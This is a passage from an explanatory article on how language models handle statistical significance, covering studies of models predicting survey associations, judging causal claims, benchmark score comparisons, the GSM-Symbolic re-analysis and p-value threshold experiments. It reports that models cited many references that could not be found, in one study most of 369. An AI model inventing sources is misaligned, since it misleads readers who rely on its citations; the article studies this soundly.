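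Exposures that are each weakly associated with a trait can explain more of its variation when combined. A set of 20 exposures explained 43% of the variation in triglycerides, a blood fat doctors use to assess heart disease risk. That was the highest figure for any trait, and the median across 119 traits was 3.5%. These are only associations, because the survey examined each person once and cannot show whether an exposure came before a change in the trait.

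### A language model's predictions of the survey results

In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, the same three researchers and Randall Ellis also used NHANES to test how well a language model predicts such associations. They computed 115,056 correlations between 560 exposures and 268 phenotypes, using data on 80,000 US adults, and then chose three groups of 500 pairs. The first group passed the Bonferroni correction. The second passed only a looser correction, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The third passed neither.

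The researchers told an OpenAI model to act as an epidemiologist, predict the direction, size and p-value of each correlation, and rate the evidence for each pair as high, trending or borderline. In their conference abstract, they call the model ChatGPT 4o in the objective and a version of o1 in the methods. Both models are now long out of date.

The table shows how often the predicted direction matched the survey. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

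| Pairs | Same direction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "high evidence" by the model (23 pairs) | 73% | 0.49 |
| Passed the Bonferroni correction (500) | 65% | 0.25 |
| Passed only the looser correction (500) | 43% | 0.09 |
| "Borderline" | 12% | About 0 |

The 12% in the last row probably describes the 500 pairs that passed neither correction. It cannot apply to all 1,233 pairs that the model itself rated "borderline", because the whole sample would then contain at most about 410 matches, and the two middle rows imply about 540. Guessing "positive" or "negative" at random would match about half the time, so the model may often have predicted no direction and lost the point. Nobody could do much better than half on these pairs, because when a true correlation is close to zero, chance largely decides its direction in the data. The 43% is more damaging, since those correlations were strong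 enough for their direction to be fairly reliable.

The model predicted size poorly. The rank correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.21, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Patel and colleagues also could not verify 41% of the references the model cited.

The paper doesn't report how accurate the predicted p-values were, but the ratings give some indication. The model rated 1,233 pairs as borderline, and only 500 pairs in the sample were non-significant, so at least 733 of the pairs it rated borderline were significant. A model that habitually overstates evidence would not do this. "Borderline" may even have been a sensible description of many of these significant pairs, since most NHANES associations are weak, although the model could not see how weak they were.

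The comparison reveals little about whether a model can tell significance from importance. The model had to predict results, so its mistakes could come from ignorance of the subject rather than from misreading statistics. The researchers also set no threshold for how large a correlation must be to count as important. The survey is an imperfect answer key, because a model that correctly understood what an exposure does to the body would lose marks wherever confounding had reversed the association.

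### Tests of newer models

Newer models are much better at predicting published associations, but they predict associations too often. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol, which had no access to data or search, the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. When a paper had found an association, GPT-6 Sol predicted the right direction and statistical significance 83% of the time, and 87% of the time for papers that used NHANES. Its accuracy was lowest, at 62%, for studies that rely on genetic associations.

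GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted only 16% of the null results, and it predicted a significant effect for 63 of the 104 papers that found none.

Part of the improvement over the older model comes from the choice of questions. Patel and colleagues sampled from every pair they could compute and made sure that a third were non-significant. Li and colleagues used published papers, very few of which reported null results. Predicting significance is a good strategy for such papers, and a forecaster who does so could be well calibrated for published research. The same strategy would fail elsewhere. If half of the papers had reported null results and GPT-6 Sol had kept the same success rates, a little under 60% of its predictions of a significant effect would have been right.

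Li and colleagues also built 25 tasks in which models had to find and analyse public data. One was about blood magnesium and depression. The published odds ratio, a measure similar to relative risk, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.03, and the answer key was "no association". The model GLM 5.3 calculated almost identical figures. It reported that the association was not statistically significant and that the data were consistent with either a modest protective trend or no association. But it entered "negative" as the direction on the answer form, and Li and colleagues list the case as a failure. The form did disagree with the report, but the report describes the evidence better than the answer key does. A developer who trained a model on this key would teach it to report unclear results as null.

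Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B on a narrower field, the health of people who inject drugs. They asked about 28 associations whose direction they had taken from published research, and the models gave the right direction for 82% to 93% of them. They also asked about two associations for which they had judged the evidence too mixed to support a direction: homelessness with treatment for drug use, and homelessness with having injection partners who carry hepatitis C. All three models gave a direction for both, and in five of the six answers they rated the evidence as moderate.

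The models also did worse when they had to apply the associations than when they were asked about them directly. When Mao and colleagues had them generate behaviour for 224 simulated people, first as housed and then as homeless, the results reproduced only 46% to 68% of the 28 associations. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, correctly answered that homeless people share syringes more, but the people it simulated shared them slightly less when homeless. A good score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply the same facts correctly in its work.

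### Telling association from causation

A model can correctly identify an association and still be wrong about whether it is causal. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, gave eight models 17 causal claims about patients with diabetes, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported and six unsupported. The models had to classify each claim as supported or unsupported by published evidence and cite three papers for each one they classified as supported.

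Seven of the eight models accepted every supported claim, but they also accepted most of the unsupported ones. Five of the seven rejected only one of the six unsupported claims, so each scored 12 out of 17. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 11. The eighth model, GPT-4o, rejected three of the unsupported claims but also five of the supported ones.

Mistaking association for causation may not be the main reason. The models cited 369 papers, but Ahmed and colleagues could confirm the existence of only 103. Of those, 67 supported the claim and 36 did not. Just seven of the 36 reported only an association. Invented references were a far bigger problem. Some models also distinguished association from causation well when they rejected a claim. Gemini Pro, for instance, explained that a link between high blood fats and vaccination did not show causation, because age, other illnesses and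 use of healthcare could account for it.

The prompt probably encouraged agreement, since it told each model to imagine it was trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis. The study used only six unsupported claims and models that are now old, so it is better evidence of a tendency to say yes than of how often current models do so. It also tested what models recall about a claim, not whether they turn an association into a cause when summarising a paper.

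Models do better when someone supplies the numbers and asks about confounding directly. Xiang and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the details of 11 associations from four published studies. The models had to calculate each E-value, then judge whether unmeasured confounding could explain the association, answering "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". All except DeepSeek calculated every E-value correctly without being given the formula.

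The models mostly rated confounding as more likely when the effect was smaller. For two relative effects of about 1.06, on the survival of patients with Alzheimer's disease, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered "highly likely". For a relative effect of 2.41, between industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, all three answered "unlikely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. In one case, ChatGPT and Claude were more selective than the original researchers, who had dismissed confounding for three associations between smoking and lung disease, with relative effects from 1.26 to 2.13. The two models dismissed it only for the largest.

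These are sensible answers, but the prompt led the models through the reasoning step by step, and a simple rule based on the E-value would have produced much the same pattern. An E-value also can't justify the phrase "highly likely". A low E-value means that a weak confounder could explain the association, but someone still has to show that such a confounder exists.

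## Machine-learning evaluation: re-analysing differences between benchmark scores

Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can give two language models the same questions under the same conditions, as many times as their budget allows. They usually do this with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. They often call one model better because it scored a point or two higher. As with drugs and pesticides, the difference may be due to chance, and even if it isn't, it may be too small to matter.

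### Questions, runs and prompt formats

A model that scores 85% on a benchmark would have scored a little differently on other questions of the same kind. It might also score differently if it were given the same questions again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rewording the instructions can also change the score.

These sources of error shrink in different ways. Suppose researchers use n questions, run each one k times and try f prompt formats. If Q, R and F measure how much results vary between questions, runs and formats, then roughly:

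(standard error)² = Q/n + R/(n × k) + F/f

Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs. If a model gets the same 85 of 100 questions right every time, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 3.6 percentage points, and running the benchmark 50 times won't reduce it. Extra questions don't reduce the uncertainty from the question format, because every question comes in the same format. A single error bar can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains how to apply standard statistical methods to such scores.

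### The same gap with different p-values

Suppose model X scores 85% and model Y scores 86% on 10,000 questions. If a researcher treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.85 × 0.15/10,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/10,000) = 0.005, or half a point

The gap is one point, so z is about 2.

But both models answered the same questions, and a paired test uses this. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. Suppose they disagree on only 400 questions, with X alone right on 150 and Y alone right on 250. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by about √400, or 20. They actually differ by 100, so z is 5. This is McNemar's test, which McKinney and colleagues list for comparing paired yes-or-no results.

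The unpaired test gives a lower z because it assumes that one model's success on a question is independent of the other's. In that case X and Y would disagree on about 2,480 questions, and z would be 100/√2,480, or about 2.

| Questions | Test | z | p-value | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unpaired | 2.0 | 0.045 | 0.02 to 1.98 |
| 10,000 | Paired | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
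| 200 | Unpaired | 0.3 | 0.78 | −5.9 to 7.9 |

The gap is one percentage point in every row. With 200 questions, that is two questions, and pairing wouldn't help enough to make the gap statistically significant. At the same rate of disagreement, the models would differ on about eight questions, with one model right on five and the other right on three.

### When a point matters

A z of 5 makes it very likely that Y would beat X on more questions like these, in this format. Another format could reverse the order. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave small language models the same 5,000 school maths questions in five prompt formats. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini beat Mistral's Mathstral by 4.3 points in the standard format and by 4.1 when the researchers reworded the worked examples. Mathstral won by 1.5 points when the examples had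 headed sections, and by 2.3 when they were short Python programs. The choice of questions can't explain this reversal.

The answer key may also contain mistakes. If 2% of the answers in a 10,000-question benchmark are wrong, a model that has memorised the key could score up to 200 questions higher than an equally able model that answers correctly, a difference of two points, or twice the gap between X and Y. A larger benchmark with the same error rate would allow the same two-point advantage.

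A benchmark with a correct answer key may still test the wrong thing. McKinney and colleagues warn that multiple-choice medical benchmarks measure factual recall more than usefulness in practice. They recommend also testing models in the intended clinical setting, and describe a ladder of evidence from benchmarks, through silent trials in a working hospital, to randomised comparisons with routine care.

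The importance of a point also depends on what the errors cost. Suppose X and Y screen 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have sepsis:

| Model | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 450 | 50 | 1,450 | 85% |
| Y | 300 | 200 | 1,200 | 86% |

Y is more accurate than X because it raises 250 fewer false alarms, but it misses 150 more cases. A hospital should prefer X if missing a case is worse than about 1.7 false alarms, as it surely is for sepsis. McKinney and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis for problems like this. It weighs the benefit of acting on a model's output against the harm of acting unnecessarily, and compares the result with treating everyone or no one.

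McKinney and colleagues advise planning studies around a clinically important difference. This is hard to do in language-model research, because researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many measures. A developer training a model to judge importance in this field will often have no agreed answer to train it on.

### GSM-Symbolic and the claim of fragile reasoning

Długosz and colleagues re-examined *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a widely discussed study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple. Mirzadeh's team took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems, and turned each into a template. They generated 50 variants from each template, with different names and numbers, and tested 25 language models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

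Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, fell further when the researchers made the questions longer, and fell by up to 65% when they added an irrelevant remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models might have seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesised that current models could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

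They reported that the drop from originals to variants was statistically significant for nearly all the models. But their test compared the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact, although it came from only 100 questions. For Gemma2-27b-it, which fell from 92% to 88.3%, this method gives a test statistic of about 10. Allowing for chance in the original score as well reduces it to about 1.1.

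Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov applied this correction to the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). Only four of the 25 models then differed significantly; three did worse and one did better. When they tested groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 and 0.078).

Two of their four significant results may come from a mistake in the published table. It gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a variant score. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models again, Gemma-7b scored almost the same on the originals (48.0%) and the variants (47.7%), and Llama3-8b did worse on the variants, not better as in the published table.

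### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues tested 20 of the 25 models, all with downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters. Because they had the answer to every question, they could compare each original with its own variants. They used a *mixed model*, a type of statistical model that allows for groups of related observations:

log(odds of a correct answer) = a + b × variant + u

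Here the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and "variant" is 1 for a new question and 0 for an original. The term u differs between templates, so a hard template can be hard in all its versions, and the analysis doesn't treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated problems. Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio, which is below 1 if the language model did worse on the variants.

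The researchers fitted the statistical model separately for each language model. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the 100 templates with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the statistical model each time.

Eight of the 20 language models did significantly worse on the variants. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Microsoft's phi-2 did.

| Language model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio allowing for number size (p-value) |
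|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 (below 0.001) | 0.31 (below 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.24) |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.13) |
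| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.21) |

Długosz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effect is much less common than the 2024 study implied, because they treat a non-significant drop as no drop. They count Mathstral as affected after a 6.9-point drop (p = 0.042) but the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B as unaffected after a larger drop of 7.1 points (p = 0.078). An earlier version of the analysis, which fitted each statistical model only once, found ten significant drops instead of eight.

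Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average across all 20 fell by 5.3 points. If the variants had made no difference, about one model in 20 would have shown a significant change by chance. The models' results aren't independent, since they answered the same questions and many belong to the same families, but a modest general decline still seems likely. The stronger criticism is about the cause of the decline.

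### Larger numbers and other prompts

The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range did not increase significantly. Ivanova and colleagues had noticed this in the one template printed in the study. The original question had a total of 62 toys, but the template allowed only totals from 100 to 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the sums in that template correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% with smaller numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's reported drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

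Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each question by summing their base-10 logarithms, and included this total in their statistical model. The drop was then no longer statistically significant in four of the eight language models, and they treat number size as the explanation in those cases.

The odds ratios support this for some models more than others. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may account for about half of the effect on the log scale. For gemma-2b, it moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, a slightly smaller share of the effect than for phi-2, whose drop stayed significant. The p-value for gemma-2b crossed 0.05 mainly because it was already close to that threshold.

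The researchers also tested the eight models with four other prompt formats. For five of the models, the drop was not significant in any of the new formats. But the researchers had picked these eight because their drops were significant in the original format, and results selected that way tend to shrink on retesting. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to chance.

Phi-2's drop remained significant with both prompts that asked for an answer in words. When it wrote Python programs and a computer did the arithmetic, no significant drop remained, and its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% with the simpler program format. This suggests that phi-2 often set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong. Llama-3-8B had a different problem. Its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% when the researchers reworded the examples, and many of its answers were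 blank.

The only explanation the researchers found for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data, which is close to the 2024 hypothesis. They present all these explanations as hypotheses that need testing inside the models.

### The reply from Mirzadeh and colleagues

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions made by Ivanova's team, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a system that really understands a school maths problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. They therefore care less about average scores than about whether a model that solved the original problem also solves the renamed versions, which Gemma2-9b often failed to do.

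This point about consistency is reasonable, because a model could have the same average on both sets of questions and still solve different ones each time, which would be a good reason not to rely on it. But inconsistency doesn't show that a model imitates its training data instead of reasoning, since people who understand arithmetic also miscopy numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, but believe such mistakes are very rare on questions this simple.

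### Irrelevant remarks

Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions caused the largest drops in the 2024 study. In one question, a boy picks kiwis for three days and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions of this kind. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was statistically significant for every model.

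The questions may be part of the explanation. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, and scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant and passed only 117 of 945. One rejected remark was that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On questions with remarks that passed, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

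A language model chose which remarks to keep, so it may have kept those that language models find easy. When Claude Opus did the checking, it passed 36%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But with only 117 questions, a drop of a few points could go unnoticed. We also can't tell from this result how many of Apple's own remarks were ambiguous, and the one about small kiwis looks irrelevant. Still, although the 2024 drops were large and highly significant, they are weak evidence that current models can't reason, because they came from older models and from questions that nobody outside Apple could check.

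### How often papers report uncertainty

Many papers don't report enough for readers to make such checks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) sampled 320 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model graded the answers. Among the papers to which each question applied, about 46% reported any uncertainty and about 20% reported replication. A language model extracted this information and agreed with human checks about 88% of the time. The sample excludes benchmarks with fixed answer keys, where reporting habits may differ. Długosz and colleagues cite a separate review that found that statistical testing became less common in evaluations of model-written text between 2022 and 2024.

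Papers also need to report how often two models disagree. Given only that X scored 85% and Y scored 86% on 10,000 questions, a human reviewer or language model can calculate the unpaired z of 2, but not the paired z of 5, which depends on the number of disagreements. This omission limits tools such as RIGOURATE, which scores overstatement in machine-learning papers. It will persist in papers written by AI agents unless the agents publish their results for each question.

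## Experiments that change only the p-value

A language model may seem to misjudge a study because it doesn't know the subject, because it misreads the statistics, or because the answer key is wrong. Researchers can isolate errors in reading the statistics by describing one invented study repeatedly and changing only its p-value. If a model nearly always gives one answer at p = 0.049 and another at p = 0.051, the cause must be how it treats the 0.05 threshold. McShane and colleagues used this method to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for dichotomania.

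### Three questions first put to researchers

Before the models existed, McShane and Gal put these questions to researchers in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics (*Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, 2016), and then to statisticians (*Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, 2017).

The survival question describes an invented trial with terminal cancer patients. Group A wrote every day about their blessings, Group B wrote about other people's misfortunes, and the researchers followed all the patients until they died. Group A lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and Group B lived 7.5 months. The question is "Which statement is the most accurate summary of the results?" The options are that Group A lived longer on average, that Group B did, that there was no difference, and that nobody can determine which. In one version, each option begins "Speaking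 only of the subjects who took part in this particular study".

The right answer is that Group A lived longer, whatever the p-value, because the question asks only which group's average was higher, and 8.2 is more than 7.5. A p-value helps a reader judge whether the writing exercise made a difference, or whether other patients would show the same pattern.

The prediction and decision questions describe the same trial of two previously unstudied drugs, in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. The prediction question is whether a new patient from the same population is more likely, less likely or equally likely to recover on A than on B, or whether we can't tell. The decision question is which drug to advise physicians to prescribe, and the only options are A, B and "no difference".

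Since the percentages stay fixed, a different p-value implies a different number of patients. A p-value of 0.049 corresponds to about 300 patients per drug, and 0.051 to about 295. A reader who changes their answer between the two is in effect changing it because of a difference of about five patients per drug.

Researchers were much more likely to answer all three questions correctly when p was below 0.05. When p was above 0.05, they did better on the decision question than on the prediction question, and statisticians did somewhat better than other researchers.

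### Results for twelve models

McShane and colleagues put the same questions to twelve models in August and September 2024. They used ten p-values from 0.01 to 0.27 (0.26 for the drug questions) and asked each version of each question 100 times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The models had to reply with only the letter of an option. In early 2025 the researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

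The table shows how many of the 100 answers were correct on either side of 0.05, without any extra advice in the prompt.

| Model | Survival, "only of the subjects": 0.049 / 0.051 | Survival, phrase omitted: 0.049 / 0.051 | Prediction: 0.049 / 0.051 | Decision: 0.049 / 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 31 | 100 / 99 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
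| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 100 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 100 / 98 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 75 / 23 | 71 / 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 99 |
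| Claude 3 Opus | 100 / 41 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 96 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 18 |

The average for the original twelve models fell from 98 correct answers to 29 on the prediction question, and from 96 to 58 on the decision question. After these drops, the models, like the researchers, recommended drug A more often than they predicted that it would work better.

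Some models changed their answers at p-values other than 0.05. ChatGPT 4o recommended drug A 92 times at p = 0.099 and 36 times at 0.101, which suggests it was using the looser threshold of 0.10. ChatGPT 4o Mini looks almost perfect in the table, but its correct answers on the prediction question fell from 99 at 0.051 to 18 at 0.099. A few results make no sense under any threshold. With the "only of the subjects" phrase, Gemini 1.5 Flash got the survival question right 59 times at 0.099 and 100 times at 0.101.

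That phrase helped the models a lot. At p = 0.101, they answered the survival question correctly 89 times on average with it and 57 times without it. In the published tables, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100 at every p-value with the phrase, but without it the score fell from 100 at 0.049 to 0 at 0.051. The model can compare 8.2 with 7.5, so it probably treated the shorter version as a question about patients in general. That reading would justify some caution, but not caution that begins at 0.05. McShane and colleagues were surprised by the effect because the phrase had made little difference to human researchers.

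Most of the wrong answers to the survival question were "no different" or "cannot be determined". ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo also answered 258 times that Group A had lived less long, and Gemini 1.0 Pro did so 12 times. "No different" is a false description of 8.2 and 7.5 months. Without the phrase, Claude 3 Sonnet chose "no different" 1,566 times out of 3,000 across all p-values and prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 770 times and ChatGPT 4 Turbo 588 times. With the phrase, the counts fell to 776, 0 and 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never chose "no different", so its zeros must mean "cannot be determined".

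On the prediction question, nearly all the wrong answers were "cannot be determined". The twelve models rarely called the drugs equal, choosing "equally likely" in only 180 of 36,000 answers. The decision question had no option for uncertainty, and most of the wrong answers to it were "no difference".

### Adding the ASA's principles to the prompt

McShane and colleagues also added advice after the answer options, expecting it to help. The advice was either all six of the ASA's principles or only the third, which warns against relying solely on a threshold. The table gives the average number of correct answers to the prediction question across the original twelve models.

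| Advice in the prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 98 | 29 | 9 |
| All six principles | 97 | 87 | 5 | 0 |
| Third principle only | 88 | 73 | 13 | 0 |

With all six principles, the drop at 0.05 grew from 69 points to 82. Claude 3 Haiku had answered correctly every time at 0.051, but never did when given the principles. McShane and colleagues conclude that the advice did not reduce dichotomania and arguably made it worse. They suggest that text about p-values and significance may lead a model to give both more weight, and that the word "only" in the third principle may have the same effect.

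The results for the third principle alone are less clear. The drop at 0.05 shrank a little, to 60 points, because the models chose drug A less often on both sides of the threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose drug A at any of the five p-values in the published table, even 0.01. McShane and colleagues call this inexplicable, but the model may have read the principle as an instruction not to draw conclusions from p-values at all. That would be a bad reading, since 0.01 is fairly strong evidence, but it is a different mistake from treating 0.05 as special. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept a sharp threshold but moved it, scoring 100 at 0.01 and 0 at 0.049.

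The advice did help o3-mini. On the survival question with the "only of the subjects" phrase, its score at p = 0.101 rose from 15 to 61 with all six principles and to 72 with the third alone. On the prediction question, the third principle raised its score at 0.051 from 0 to 37, though its score at 0.049 was still 100. Its scores on the decision question hardly changed. One model is too few to show that reasoning models make better use of such advice, but the general conclusion that the advice doesn't help is based on the twelve older models.

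McShane and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. ChatGPT 4o cited the 5% level both when it favoured drug A at a p-value of 0.049 and when it found too little evidence at 0.051. In a handful of trials they left out the p-value, and models still remarked that the summary didn't include whether the difference was significant. McShane and colleagues take this as a sign that dichotomania may be deeply ingrained. This is weak evidence, because a careful statistician would also object that there is no way to judge how much of the difference is due to chance from a summary with neither a p-value nor a sample size.

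### Whether "cannot be determined" is a mistake

The survival question has an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute, at least when the phrase is included. The prediction question is harder to score. McShane and colleagues count "more likely to recover" on drug A as correct at every p-value, but their argument assumes a *flat prior*, meaning that every size of difference between the drugs was equally plausible before the trial.

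Suppose the trial finds a difference D with standard error s. Under a flat prior, the true difference then has a normal distribution centred on D with standard deviation s. The probability that it is above zero is Φ(D/s), or Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The two-sided p-value is 2 × (1 − Φ(z)), which gives the rule already used for the blood-pressure drugs:

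probability that drug A is better = 1 − p/2

This gives 0.9755 at p = 0.049 and 0.9745 at p = 0.051. At p = 0.26 it is 0.87, so "more likely" is still the best answer.

A flat prior favors drug A because it treats enormous effects as no less plausible than small ones. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023), van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues replaced it with a prior based on 23,551 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. An observed z is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus random error of known size, so they could estimate the spread of the true effects from the spread of z across all the trials. They then calculated how often a trial's result has the same sign as the true effect.

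| p-value | Direction correct |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 52% |

The fall from 95% to 91% arises because each row covers a range of p-values, not because of a sharp drop at 0.05. Their fitted distribution gives about 92.8% at 0.049 and 92.6% at 0.051. The trial of the invented drugs may not resemble a typical Cochrane trial, but drug A is very likely to be better on either calculation.

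"Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer if "determined" means "established beyond reasonable doubt", since someone could fairly say that a 7% chance of being wrong is too high. Some of the best-known critics of significance testing would sympathize. Gelman and Carlin (2017), in *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, recommend "saying No to binary conclusions" and think the deeper error is demanding more certainty than the data can supply. They also include the Bayesian reading of p-values among the remedies that won't work on their own. But the task is to choose the "most accurate" statement, assuming there are no earlier studies, and a 93% chance is good support for a claim as modest as "more likely". On balance the scoring seems right to me, but a model that chose "cannot be determined" throughout would deserve some credit.

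That defence does not cover a model that switches its answer at 0.05. Suppose a reader wants to be at least c sure before choosing drug A. Under the flat prior, the reader should choose A in both cases if c is below 0.9745, and "cannot be determined" in both if c is above 0.9755. The reader should switch only if c falls in that gap of 0.001, and the question gives no reason to put it there. The same argument works with the Cochrane figures.

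A regulator can legitimately set a fixed threshold before a trial to limit how often it approves useless drugs, and any such rule needs a cutoff. But nobody had set a rule here. Even for the decision question, a physician who must prescribe one of two drugs and knows nothing else about them should pick the one with the better record, whatever the p-value.

Critics have also objected that the question leaves out information a physician would need. One reader, commenting on a blog post about the human study, also titled *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), argued that the right answer was "not enough info" because drugs differ in side effects and price. Another replied that the question asked only how to maximise the chance of recovery. That reply worked for the version under discussion, which asked what a patient would take. The objection is stronger against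 the version for the models, which asks what to advise physicians and doesn't mention maximising recovery. But it still can't justify answering "no difference", or changing the answer when the p-value crosses 0.05.

The scoring also has a weakness for training. The correct option never changes, so a model that picked the bigger number and ignored the p-value would score 100 everywhere without learning that evidence at p = 0.01 is much stronger than evidence at p = 0.26. Asking for a probability would show whether a model uses the p-value, since under a flat prior the answer should fall smoothly from about 99% at p = 0.01 to 87% at p = 0.26.

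### Recognising false statements about statistics

Models do much better when someone shows them a statistical error and asks whether it is one. *Better ask ChatGPT?!* (Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil, 2025) tested three models on 26 common misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and statistical power from a well-known list by Greenland and colleagues. One prompt explained that the statement concerned significance testing, while the other asked only whether it was true or false.

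| Model | Rejected, with context | Fully correct explanation, with context | Rejected, without context | Fully correct explanation, without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 of 26 | 21 | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 25 | 22 | 23 | 18 |

The prompt affected the results more than the choice of model did. Without context, the models rejected 82% of the false statements about single p-values but 60% of those about confidence intervals.

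But every statement on the list is false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get full marks. The smallest model's perfect score may partly reflect a prompt that made it more likely to answer "false". A fairer test would mix in true statements.

In 2026, *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* compared six models on a similar list, again with only false statements. The models rejected most of them. They made more mistakes when given all 25 at once than when given one at a time, and some made none when given one at a time. But when they explained why a statement was wrong, they often added new errors. They applied thresholds as a ritual, gave the hypothesis of no effect a special status, and interpreted confidence intervals with too much certainty.

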